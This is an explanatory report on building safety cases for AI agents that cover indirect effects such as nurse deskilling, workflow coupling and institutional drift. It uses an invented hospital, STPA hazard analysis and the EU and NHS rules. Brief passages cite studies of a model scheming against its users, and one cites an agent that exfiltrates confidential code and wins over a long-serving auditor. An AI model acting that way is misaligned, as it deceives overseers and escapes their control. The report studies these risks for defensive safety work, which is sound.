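# Indirect effects of AI agents in institutions and how safety cases can account for them

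## What a safety case is and what counts as an indirect effect

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a booking system or a patient database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that deployments of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous over the same period. A hospital, bank or airline that wants to use an agent has to decide whether it is safe enough. An established way to make and defend that decision is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

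A safety case usually relies on people as well as software. A hospital may count on its nurses to catch an agent's mistakes, while the agent's presence slowly changes how well they can do so. Such changes are the agent's indirect effects. A safety case that leaves them out can be wrong a year after launch, even if it was sound at first.

AI agents vary in how much they do alone. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, considers how hard a system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it copes with the unexpected and how far it works without human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which an AI "tool" leaves the human in full control of the task, while an AI "expert" leads the work and the human gives guidance or does subtasks. According to the same paper, most agents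 are not fully autonomous. An institution can give an agent more autonomy without changing the software, by letting it file decisions that a staff member used to sign.

Two parties matter throughout. The developer builds the agent, and the deployer is the institution that puts it to work. (Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for the company that builds and runs the application, which here falls under the developer.)

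### Claim, argument, evidence and defeater

Safety cases entered formal use in the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to fields such as carmaking and healthcare (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* gives much the same definition for the clinical safety case, which supports the release of health software.

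*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) lists the parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

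Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, use the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Suppose the evidence is a wind reading at the launch site, and the argument is that the flight is safe because the reading is below the drone's rated limit. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Gohar and colleagues' defeater for the drone claim is that wind shear or turbulence may occur at higher altitude.

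The gauge reading may be accurate, but the wind on the ground may differ from the wind in the air above it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls this an "undercutting" defeater because it challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. A broken gauge would be an "undermining" defeater because it makes the evidence unreliable. A crash yesterday by the same model of drone in a lighter wind would be a "rebutting" defeater, a direct reason to think the claim is false.

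Real safety cases combine many such steps, often in a diagram that uses one of several notations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the top-level claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is supported by two sub-claims, that the system would not make conventional attackers more capable and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Each sub-claim then needs its own support.

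With most indirect effects, the developer's measurement of the agent's error rate can stay accurate but no longer support the conclusion that the hospital is safe with the agent in it. It therefore matters when a safety case ends, because a case that closes at launch cannot include changes that happen months later. Feakins and colleagues describe the traditional safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until the system's retirement, and they criticise much recent work on advanced AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy.

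### Direct and indirect effects

A direct effect is the result of a single agent action, such as a patient waiting too long because the agent filed a suspected cancer referral as routine. An indirect effect is a change in people, workflows or rules caused by deploying the agent, such as a team losing a skill. A rough test is whether reversing one action would undo the problem. Someone can move the misfiled referral back to the urgent list, but no similar correction would restore the team's skill.

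*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, makes a similar distinction. Its primary effects are a model's immediate outputs. Secondary effects are changes in daily workflows, job roles and how teams make decisions, and over longer periods these can add up to tertiary effects, such as changes in productivity. The framework classes everything past the immediate output as a higher-order effect, including shifts in workflow, decision-making authority and long-term skill retention. Three forms of indirect effect correspond closely to those examples.

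- **Deskilling** is loss of the ability to do a task without the agent, including the failure of newcomers to acquire it. Imagine an airline whose planners have let an agent draw up routes for two years. The experienced planners are slow when the agent goes down, and the recent hires have never planned a route by hand.
- **Workflow coupling** is dependence between processes that lets a fault, delay or surge in one spread to another. Imagine that an agent in an outpatient clinic starts ordering more blood tests. The laboratory also serves the intensive care unit, which now waits longer for its results.
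- **Institutional drift** is gradual movement of actual practice, rules and authority away from what the safety case assumed. Imagine a bank where an officer must approve every loan the agent proposes. After six quiet months a manager waives the check for small loans, and then twice raises the limit for "small".

Some changes that undermine a safety case fall outside this definition. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on models owned by another company, which may update them without notice. If an update raises the agent's error rate, the extra errors are direct effects because the agent itself has changed. Indirect effects can also be beneficial. Nurses who spend less time sorting paperwork may spend more time with patients, and a safety case can legitimately count that benefit if someone measures it.

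### Why tests of the agent alone miss them

Developers test AI systems largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Few of these tasks resemble work inside an organisation. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) reports that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks (23 percent) are presented as covering at least one of six dimensions of how organisations structure work.

Better benchmarks would narrow that gap but not close it. Even a flawless test of referral sorting, built from thousands of real cases, might run in an afternoon without any nurse taking part. Indirect effects take months of use to develop, and they appear in people and procedures, so the agent's own record may look the same in the twelfth month as in the first. According to *Reality Check* (2025), benchmarking's biggest weakness is arguably that it cannot account for how people and AI depend on each other, including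 how people interpret and act on the AI's output. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) adds that organisations therefore have little way of knowing whether a system creates value or only moves burdens to another part of the workflow.

Indirect effects can also occur without a malfunction. When an agent is nearly always right, its reviewers get little practice at catching errors, and managers have a defensible reason to relax the checks. An agent with a higher test score may therefore have a larger indirect effect.

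The agent's test results are still necessary, because they supply the error rate from which any estimate has to start. Trials with staff add more evidence, but a two-week pilot measures how well nurses check the agent when they were sorting referrals themselves two weeks earlier. It gives little evidence of how well the same nurses will check it in two years, or how well their successors will.

Bodies that work on safety cases have acknowledged the gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute described one of its templates as a proof of concept covering a subset of the relevant arguments, and wrote that a full safety case would also argue for factors such as a sound safety culture and proper staff training. The Singapore Consensus calls for analysis of how deployments interact with existing social and economic structures, and notes that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI.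 In healthcare, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that the current standards, last revised in 2018, do not adequately address AI, and warns that interconnected systems may create new ways for patients to be harmed.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

People worried that automation weakens the skills it relies on long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process industries, where operators monitor a plant from a control room, and includes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever remains. Usually the operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

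Taking over from the machine is harder because skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the machine may have become a novice again. And because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, and they build it only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Someone called in suddenly also lacks the feel for the plant's current state that manual operators used to get by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift.

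Bainbridge then considered the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", but later operators would never have had those skills.

Monitoring fails instead because people cannot stay attentive to a source where little happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on such a source for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring also has a logical problem: the institution bought the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is deciding well.

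Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of degrading quietly. They led her to a final irony, that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. The half-hour figure also does not carry over directly, because a nurse who reads one referral after another is busier than an operator who stares at a steady dial. The general pattern has lasted, though. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review built on case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies were still present. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push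 Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and how much skill people lose would have to be measured separately.

### OpenAI's list of 2023

Forty years after Bainbridge, Shavit and colleagues described four indirect impacts of agents across society as a whole. These impacts arise from the use of many AI systems together and from how people react to those systems. At the time, systems such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

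They called the first impact "adoption races", in which firms that fear falling behind may adopt agents before vetting them, especially agents that succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases. They also expected agents to displace some workers and to benefit people and firms unevenly. Finally, they expected the balance between attack and defence to shift, for instance if agents made cyberattacks easy to multiply while monitoring still needed humans.

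Their remaining item, correlated failures, is the most relevant to a single institution. Agents built from similar data and methods can fail in the same way at the same time. Shavit and colleagues imagined a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1 percent of the time, with a few staff to handle those failures. A rare fault that stops every chatbot at once would halt loan approval. Because the fault is rare, an employee who wanted to keep more staff in reserve would struggle to justify the cost. They added that, over the longer term, human expertise may atrophy until people depend on the agents entirely.

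The loan example is hypothetical, and the white paper doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. The paper is mainly useful to someone writing a safety case as a list of pressures. For example, an adoption race might lead a manager to loosen a check that the safety case relies on.

### An invented hospital

Numbers make these effects easier to follow, so one invented hospital serves as the running example. All of its figures are made up.

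The hospital receives 1,000 referrals a week, of which 50 are urgent. Nurses used to sort them alone and missed 3 percent of the urgent ones, or 1.5 a week. That is the baseline, the level of harm before the agent was introduced. The hospital now uses an agent that sorts the referrals and orders routine tests. On its own the agent misses 4 percent of urgent cases, or 2 a week, which is more than the nurses missed, so the hospital has nurses check its decisions. The claim that the new arrangement is safer than the old one depends on that checking.

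Two quantities describe the checking. The share reviewed, *s*, is the fraction of the agent's decisions that a person checks. The catch rate, *c*, is the fraction of the agent's errors that a reviewer finds among the decisions checked. Of the agent's 2 misses a week, nurses look at 2 × *s* and catch 2 × *s* × *c*. What remains is:

missed cases per week = 2 × (1 − *s* × *c*)

The formula assumes that errors are equally common in the decisions nurses check and those they skip, and that a nurse who finds an error corrects it in time. It counts only missed urgent cases, so it leaves out unnecessary tests and routine referrals marked urgent.

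At launch the nurses check everything, so *s* = 1, and they find three-quarters of the agent's errors, so *c* = 0.75. They recognised 97 percent of urgent cases unaided, but two things could make them less likely to catch the agent's misses. The cases an agent gets wrong may well be the difficult ones, and people are more inclined to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, a tendency that Mitchell and colleagues list as anchoring bias. With these values the hospital misses 2 × (1 − 1 × 0.75) = 0.5 urgent cases a week, a third of the baseline.

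## Deciding what the safety case covers and who answers for it

Before anyone at the hospital writes an argument, someone has to decide which parts of the hospital's work the safety case covers, what level of harm to compare the agent with, how long the conclusion holds, and which duties fall to the developer and which to the hospital. These decisions largely determine whether the case can include indirect effects at all.

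### The boundary of the system

The narrowest boundary includes only the agent. This is attractive because the developer can test the agent before any hospital buys it, the results apply to many customers, and nobody has to make claims about how tired nurses behave. But a case about the agent alone would leave out the nurses' checks, which are the only reason the invented hospital's new arrangement is safer than the old one.

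The boundary can also be too wide. If it includes the laboratory, the family doctors who write the referrals and the region's nursing schools, the hospital has to defend claims about organisations it doesn't control. People notice this mistake early because nobody can finish the safety case. A boundary that is too narrow takes longer to notice and does more damage, because patients can wait too long even while every claim in the case remains true.

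Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the problem for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants the programmers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model, and the safety team has to consider whether the agent's code could lead a robot to hurt someone. The team writes a "system-in-context" description, which states what the safety case is about:

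- **Assured.** RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, meaning the model, the software around it and its permissions. It also vouches for the checks on the agent's code, the physical safeguards on the robots and the monitoring of the agent's effects on other company systems.
- **Relied on but not assured.** This covers the model as Google supplies it, the internet and wider network, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law and its regulators, and the person who makes the decision.
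- **Delegated or out of scope.** Separate safety cases deal with human malice and with the agent's honest mistakes. A full defence of the company's cybersecurity is out of scope.
- **Able to change.** The description records how the system may change while the claim is in force.

The first version of RobotCorp's safety case was impossible to make. It became feasible when the team widened the system to include the whole software development process, the way the company learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings, which gave them more places to put controls. They also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. The trial was a twelve-week exercise, and most of the evidence for the controls does not exist yet. It demonstrates well how to draw a boundary, but we can't learn from it whether the resulting deployment would be safe.

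The "relied on but not assured" category is only suitable for things that the agent does not affect. Suppose the hospital puts the laboratory's capacity in this category. The agent orders tests from that laboratory, so it can use up capacity that the safety case assumes will be available. The number of tests it orders therefore belongs inside the boundary, even if the running of the laboratory stays outside. RobotCorp's team found a similar gap when they compared their safety case with British guidance on insider threats. They were surprised to find that they had not considered the agent's possible influence over employees.

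### The baseline

RobotCorp uses an absolute limit. The chance of unacceptable harm over three months must be below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. An absolute limit doesn't depend on how well people did before, but someone has to justify the number, and Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for this one as an open defeater. The hospital can more easily set a relative limit, by comparing the number of urgent cases the agent misses with the 1.5 a week that its nurses used to miss.

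That comparison leaves room for a large decline. By the formula for missed cases, the new arrangement does no worse than the old one as long as *s* × *c* is at least 0.25, and at launch it is 0.75. The hospital could halve the share reviewed and see the catch rate fall to 0.5 before missed cases returned to 1.5 a week. It would then have lost all the benefit without breaching the claim that the agent makes things no worse. A claim that missed cases will stay at the launch figure of 0.5 a week would expose the decline much sooner, but ordinary fluctuation would also breach it. It seems sensible to use the old arrangement as the baseline for the formal claim and to record the launch figure beside it.

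When the hospital measures its baseline matters even more. Suppose that after two years the nurses have lost skill and would now miss 6 percent of urgent cases if they worked alone, or 3 a week. If the hospital adopts 3 as its new baseline, even an unchecked agent, which misses 2 a week, will appear to cut missed cases by a third, because the agent has weakened the nurses' skills.

It is still reasonable to measure again after launch, because the mix of patients changes and a manager deciding whether to switch the agent off today needs to know how the nurses would do today. The hospital can keep both figures if it uses the rate from before launch to judge the deployment and the current rate to plan for working without the agent. Rates work better than weekly counts, which rise with the number of referrals. The hospital has to take the first measurement before launch, because nobody can recover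 it afterwards.

### The period of validity

RobotCorp's claim is valid for three months. If the model version, the surrounding software or the permissions change during that time, the agent may still propose code, but it can't add any to the product until the new configuration passes the checks.

A longer period saves work, and staff who approve nearly the same document every few weeks may stop reading it. But a safety case with no end date can become badly inaccurate without anyone noticing. For example, eighteen months after launch it may still cite a catch rate from the second week.

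All of RobotCorp's triggers for a new check concern the agent. The team member who played the decision-maker for this part of the trial was unsure how human overseers would behave when they had a lot to review. They also noted that the agent could become more capable in practice as it grew familiar with the code and its reviewers, without any change that would trigger a check. In the hospital, the whole team of reviewing nurses could change while the software stayed the same. The hospital's triggers should therefore include changes in the share of output that nurses review and in the number and experience of those nurses.

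Short renewal periods can also hide slow change. If the catch rate falls by 0.03 each quarter, no single drop looks alarming, but after two years the rate has fallen from 0.75 to 0.51 and missed cases have nearly doubled, from 0.5 to 0.98 a week. Each renewal should therefore include a comparison with launch as well as with the previous quarter.

### The duties of developer and deployer

A developer knows its agent best and can spot a fault that recurs at many hospitals. The hospital hires and trains the nurses, sets their workload and decides how much they check. The developer can't see when a ward manager waives a check, so it can't cover everything in the safety case by itself, even though a small hospital might prefer that.

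RobotCorp tried to use a safety case published by its supplier, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The case was that DeepMind's model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its users don't share. An external review had already found faults in the case. Barrett and colleagues also thought it was a basic mismatch for RobotCorp, because it covered Google's internal use and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model.

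They recommend that developers supply a component safety case, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. It would state the conditions under which the claims hold, the known ways the model can fail, and test results for an identified configuration. According to the same paper, developers of the most advanced AI do not currently provide customers with component safety cases, so for now the deployer has to do much of the work.

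Under a reasonable split, the developer answers for the agent's error rate under stated conditions, and the hospital answers for keeping to those conditions and for the values of *s* and *c*. People tend to discover a bad split after an accident. For example, the developer may state in its manual that a nurse must check every decision, and the hospital may quote the developer's error rate in its safety case, when neither has ever measured whether the nurses' checks find any errors.

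### The hospital's description

With those choices made, the invented hospital can fill in the same description as RobotCorp. All the entries are made up.

| Part of the description | What the hospital writes | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | The agent as configured, with permission to sort referrals and order routine tests; the nurses' checks; the number of tests the agent orders; sorting by hand when the agent is down | The hospital |
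| Relied on but not assured | The model as supplied, with its 4 percent miss rate | The developer |
| Relied on but not assured | The accuracy of referral letters | The family doctors |
| Delegated | Cyberattacks and deliberate misuse, in a separate safety case | The hospital's IT security team |
| Out of scope | The agent's effect on nurses' pay and on the nursing profession | Nobody, for the purposes of this case |
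| Changes that need a new check | A new model version, wider permissions, a share reviewed below 1, fewer or less experienced reviewers | The hospital, with notice from the developer |
| Baseline and period | 3 percent of urgent cases missed, measured before launch; valid for three months | The hospital |

Until a new check is complete, the agent may suggest a priority for each referral, but a nurse has to make the decision.

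### Whether indirect effects belong in a safety case

A traditional safety engineer would find some of these entries out of place. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened as AI has advanced. In safety science, the discipline behind many industrial standards, a safe system is commonly one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms that affect mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and drawbacks in this change and don't judge whether it is progress on the whole.

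A critic can build on this by arguing that if a safety case has to cover everything an agent does to an institution, vague worries will fill it and make the serious hazards harder to find. Diffuse effects may also be impossible to assure. One of RobotCorp's open defeaters is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and the team rated it as severe and judged that it could not be resolved by more evidence or better arguments. The critic can add that hospitals already have managers who look after training and staffing, and that the future of the nursing profession is a matter for society at large.

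The argument for including deskilling starts with the hospital's claim that patients are safer because nurses check the agent. The hospital has to be able to defend that checking for as long as it relies on it. The harm in question is that a patient's cancer goes untreated for too long, which is harm to health in the traditional, narrow sense. Deskilling is a new cause of that harm, so including it doesn't widen the concept of safety. Traditional safety work also looks at how systems affect the people who operate them. Fearnley and Habli, for example, mention pilots whose attention lapses because a cockpit display shows too much at once.

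I find this persuasive for effects on the checks themselves, but the objection about assurance still has some merit. The hospital can measure whether nurses' catch rate has fallen, but not changes that nobody has thought of, so the safety case should leave that defeater open and make a more modest claim. Managers can run the training, but the safety case then depends on their doing so and should cite the results.

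This suggests that the safety case should cover an indirect effect if that effect can make one of its claims false. Loss of skill among the reviewing nurses qualifies because it can push *s* × *c* below 0.25. A backlog at the laboratory also qualifies if the hospital claims that the agent doesn't delay urgent results. Boredom among nurses qualifies only if it makes them less careful or drives experienced staff away. A change in nurses' pay across the region doesn't qualify, however much it matters to the nurses.

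An author can get around the test by claiming very little. For example, no indirect effect could falsify the statement that the agent missed 4 percent of urgent cases in last year's trial. The test therefore has to start from the claim that the decision requires, which here is that patients are at least as safe as before. Barrett and colleagues usefully suggest that reviewers ask whether a case is coherent only because someone has narrowed the system boundary.

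### Duties under England's clinical safety standards

Deployers in healthcare already have some duties of this kind. England has two clinical safety standards, first introduced in 2009. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to manage clinical risk, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use the systems. It covers risks during use as well as at introduction, so a hospital could record a falling catch rate under it without a new rule.

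Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions of the standards, according to the background to the current review. This is weaker than a duty to comply. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a 2023 guide for adopters, is less exact and describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has since provided for a stronger duty. A change that came into force on 7 July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another on 5 February 2026 allowed the duty to extend to IT providers. NHS England explains that the weaker wording still governs the present versions, but that future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

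Those revisions are under way. The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In earlier focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers asked for stronger monitoring after launch. Until new versions appear, a hospital that wants to cover indirect effects has to use standards that give little specific guidance on them.

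### Duties under the EU AI Act

The main law for a hospital in the European Union is the AI Act, whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer in this report.

*Article 14*, as presented on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. *Article 26*, on the same website, requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

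Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division doesn't match the causes of the problem. Automation bias arises at the deployer, where people oversee the system, and depends partly on how the organisation works. Yet the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of it. They also recount that the European Parliament warned in an opinion that reliance on AI can extend a system's autonomy beyond its original supporting role and deprive people of the chance to refine their skills. This describes institutional drift and deskilling fairly closely, but the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, do not include the explicit warning.

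As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Every deployer must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but the same regulation softened this duty so that deployers don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

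Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption is poorly suited to indirect effects, because a private hospital could halve its checking without changing the agent's design.

It is unclear whether the referral agent would count as high-risk. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, but this agent sorts outpatient referrals. It might still qualify as a medical product that needs an outside assessment. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Under the draft, one module with a listed use can make a whole combined system high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.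 A hospital that buys referral sorting and emergency triage as one system may therefore take on duties that the referral agent alone would not bring.

Even when the duties apply, neither article will require anyone to measure a catch rate or test how well nurses work without the agent. Article 26 does require deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But a hospital that keeps them only that long will have no logs from launch to compare with those from its second year.

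## Finding the indirect effects before deployment

The hospital can only account for indirect effects that someone has thought of. The usual way to look for problems is to gather a few people and ask what could go wrong. They will probably think of mistakes the agent might make, because those are easier to imagine than an agent that works well for two years while the checks around it get worse.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more structured way to search for indirect effects. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen when nothing has broken. Rental cars in Washington State once could not drive off the ferries they were on. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries had moved the cars. The ferries and the devices all worked as designed,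 but the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who listed the ways each part could fail would have had trouble finding this problem.

### The four steps of STPA

Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the whole system, so "the operator is distracted" doesn't qualify because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. Naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. They suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

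The one loss the invented hospital lists is a patient dying or suffering lasting harm because treatment came too late. The two hazards it lists are an urgent referral waiting in the routine queue and an urgent test result reaching a ward later than the ward needs it.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom, with arrows pointing down for instructions and up for feedback. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also counts training and government regulation as controllers. Every controller acts on a "process model", its beliefs about the thing it controls. A manager who believes nurses catch three-quarters of the agent's errors will act on that belief whether or not it is still true.

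To work out what feedback a controller needs, analysts ask what information each of its responsibilities requires and how the controller would get it. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary, and stronger pedals would not have corrected that.

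The hospital's control structure has four controllers. All the entries are made up.

| Controller | Instructions it gives | What it has to know | Feedback it gets at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Sets the share reviewed, the staffing and the agent's permissions | How much nurses check, and how many errors they catch | A weekly count of the decisions nurses overturn |
| Nurses | Accept or overturn the agent's priority | Whether the referral is urgent | The referral letter and the agent's explanation |
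| Agent | Sets priorities and orders routine tests | Whether the referral is urgent, and whether the laboratory has room | The referral letter and the patient's record |
| Test services | Decide which samples to run first | Which results are urgent | The label on each sample |

Some gaps are visible already. The agent needs to know whether the laboratory has room, and nothing in the last column would tell it.

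In the third step, analysts go through the instructions one at a time and ask how each could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways: the controller doesn't give the instruction when it should, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, management's decision to waive the nurses' check for one clinic could be unsafe because the agent still misses urgent cases there, or because the waiver continues after a new version of the model arrives. Whether an instruction is unsafe depends on the context, since designers would not have included one that was always unsafe. Analysts also ignore existing safeguards at this stage, so they keep a nurse's wrong approval on the list even if a consultant might notice it later.

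The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would do the unsafe thing. It may have broken down, or another controller may have given it a bad instruction. Its rule for deciding may have been wrong from the start or become inadequate as conditions changed. Its beliefs may be false because feedback was wrong, late, ignored or never existed. A correct instruction can also go astray before it reaches whoever should carry it out. Newcomers often get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal template, which also helps reviewers find gaps. Indirect effects turn up mostly in scenarios where a rule that was once right has become inadequate or where feedback doesn't exist.

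The scenarios then become requirements. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a clinical application of STPA, mentions timing limits, confirmation steps and changes to procedures, all worded so that someone can test them.

### Three scenarios for the hospital

**Deskilling.** The unsafe action is that a nurse accepts a "routine" label on an urgent referral. Eighteen months after launch, the nurses have seen so few errors that they skim the letters, and the newest nurses have never sorted referrals alone. Management still believes that the catch rate is 0.75. Its only feedback is the number of decisions that nurses overturn. Suppose the number of mislabeled urgent cases they correct has fallen from 1.5 a week to 0.9. The catch rate may have dropped to 0.45, in which case nurses now miss 1.1 urgent cases a week. Or the nurses may be as careful as ever and the agent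 may have improved to 1.2 errors a week, in which case they miss only 0.3. The count can't distinguish between these explanations. The missing feedback is a direct measurement of the catch rate, which requires some cases where the hospital already knows the right answer.

**Workflow coupling.** An agent in the outpatient department orders routine blood tests when the laboratory is already full. This action is unsafe even though each order follows the clinical guidelines. The laboratory runs urgent samples first, but all samples now wait at the same reception desk before anyone reads their labels, so the routine orders delay the urgent samples too. The intensive care unit complains about late results and the laboratory asks for more staff, but nobody connects the delay with the agent. The missing feedback is the length of the laboratory's queue, which should reach both the agent and the managers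 who set its permissions.

**Institutional drift.** The unsafe action is a manager waiving the nurses' check in a clinic where the agent still misses urgent cases. The manager points out that nurses there haven't caught a missed urgent case all quarter. But in a clinic with a twentieth of the hospital's urgent referrals, the agent would be expected to miss only about 1.3 cases in thirteen weeks, and nurses would catch about one of them. If the misses occur independently, there is more than a one-in-three chance that nurses would catch none in a quarter. Other managers copy the waiver in their own clinics. The missing feedback is the total number of waivers. Because no one adds them up, the person who signed the safety case still believes that nurses check everything.

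In all three scenarios, the agent performs at least as well as it did in its tests. The staff also follow sensible rules, except perhaps the nurses who skim.

Real institutions have gaps like these. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) used STPA to study a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool applies written rules and is not an AI agent, but a caseworker has the final say, much as the nurses do. The city's own rights assessment included a question about which error measures were used. The answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues also found that staff might handle each complaint separately and never look for patterns, which could leave a systematic fault uncorrected.

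City staff mapped the system in one workshop, and ombudsmen and civil society groups mapped it in another. One of the outsiders noted that the city's public register stresses that caseworkers make the decision but can't show the conditions they work under. Caseworkers might, for example, be short of time and have to justify every disagreement with the tool to quality assurance staff. Only six people drew maps, and the ombudsmen's staff added little, partly because they think more about the people affected than about systems. Even so, the hospital would do well to invite a laboratory supervisor, an intensive care nurse and someone hired at a pilot site since the agent was introduced there.

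### Whether STPA finds more than a brainstorm

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that those methods found and many more, at lower cost. Both of them teach the method, and their handbook supports this strong claim only by citing talks at STPA workshops. The comparisons were also with other formal techniques, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident through the failures that could cause it, so a hospital can't learn from them how STPA compares with an ordinary meeting.

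In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might smuggle out confidential code. Mylius examined four unsafe actions in detail and identified causes that, if addressed, would strengthen the safety case. In one scenario, staff detect a theft but delay the shutdown because a project is urgent. In another, the agent wins over a human auditor who has dealt with it for a long time.

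Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence doesn't establish that unstructured analysis would miss them, because the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and nobody held a brainstorm on the same scenario for comparison. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, turned STPA and STAMP, the theory of accidents behind it, into a set of prompts. Several suit the hospital well: an organisation that depends on an AI system may be unwilling to switch it off, people may relax a rule after a quiet period that was only luck, and controllers may hold an outdated picture of what they control. However, the study covers one simple loop in which people control a system that contains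 AI. It leaves out higher layers of management and connections between separate systems, where much of the drift and coupling would arise. It includes no comparison with other methods, and its authors say they know of no technique that can guarantee a complete list.

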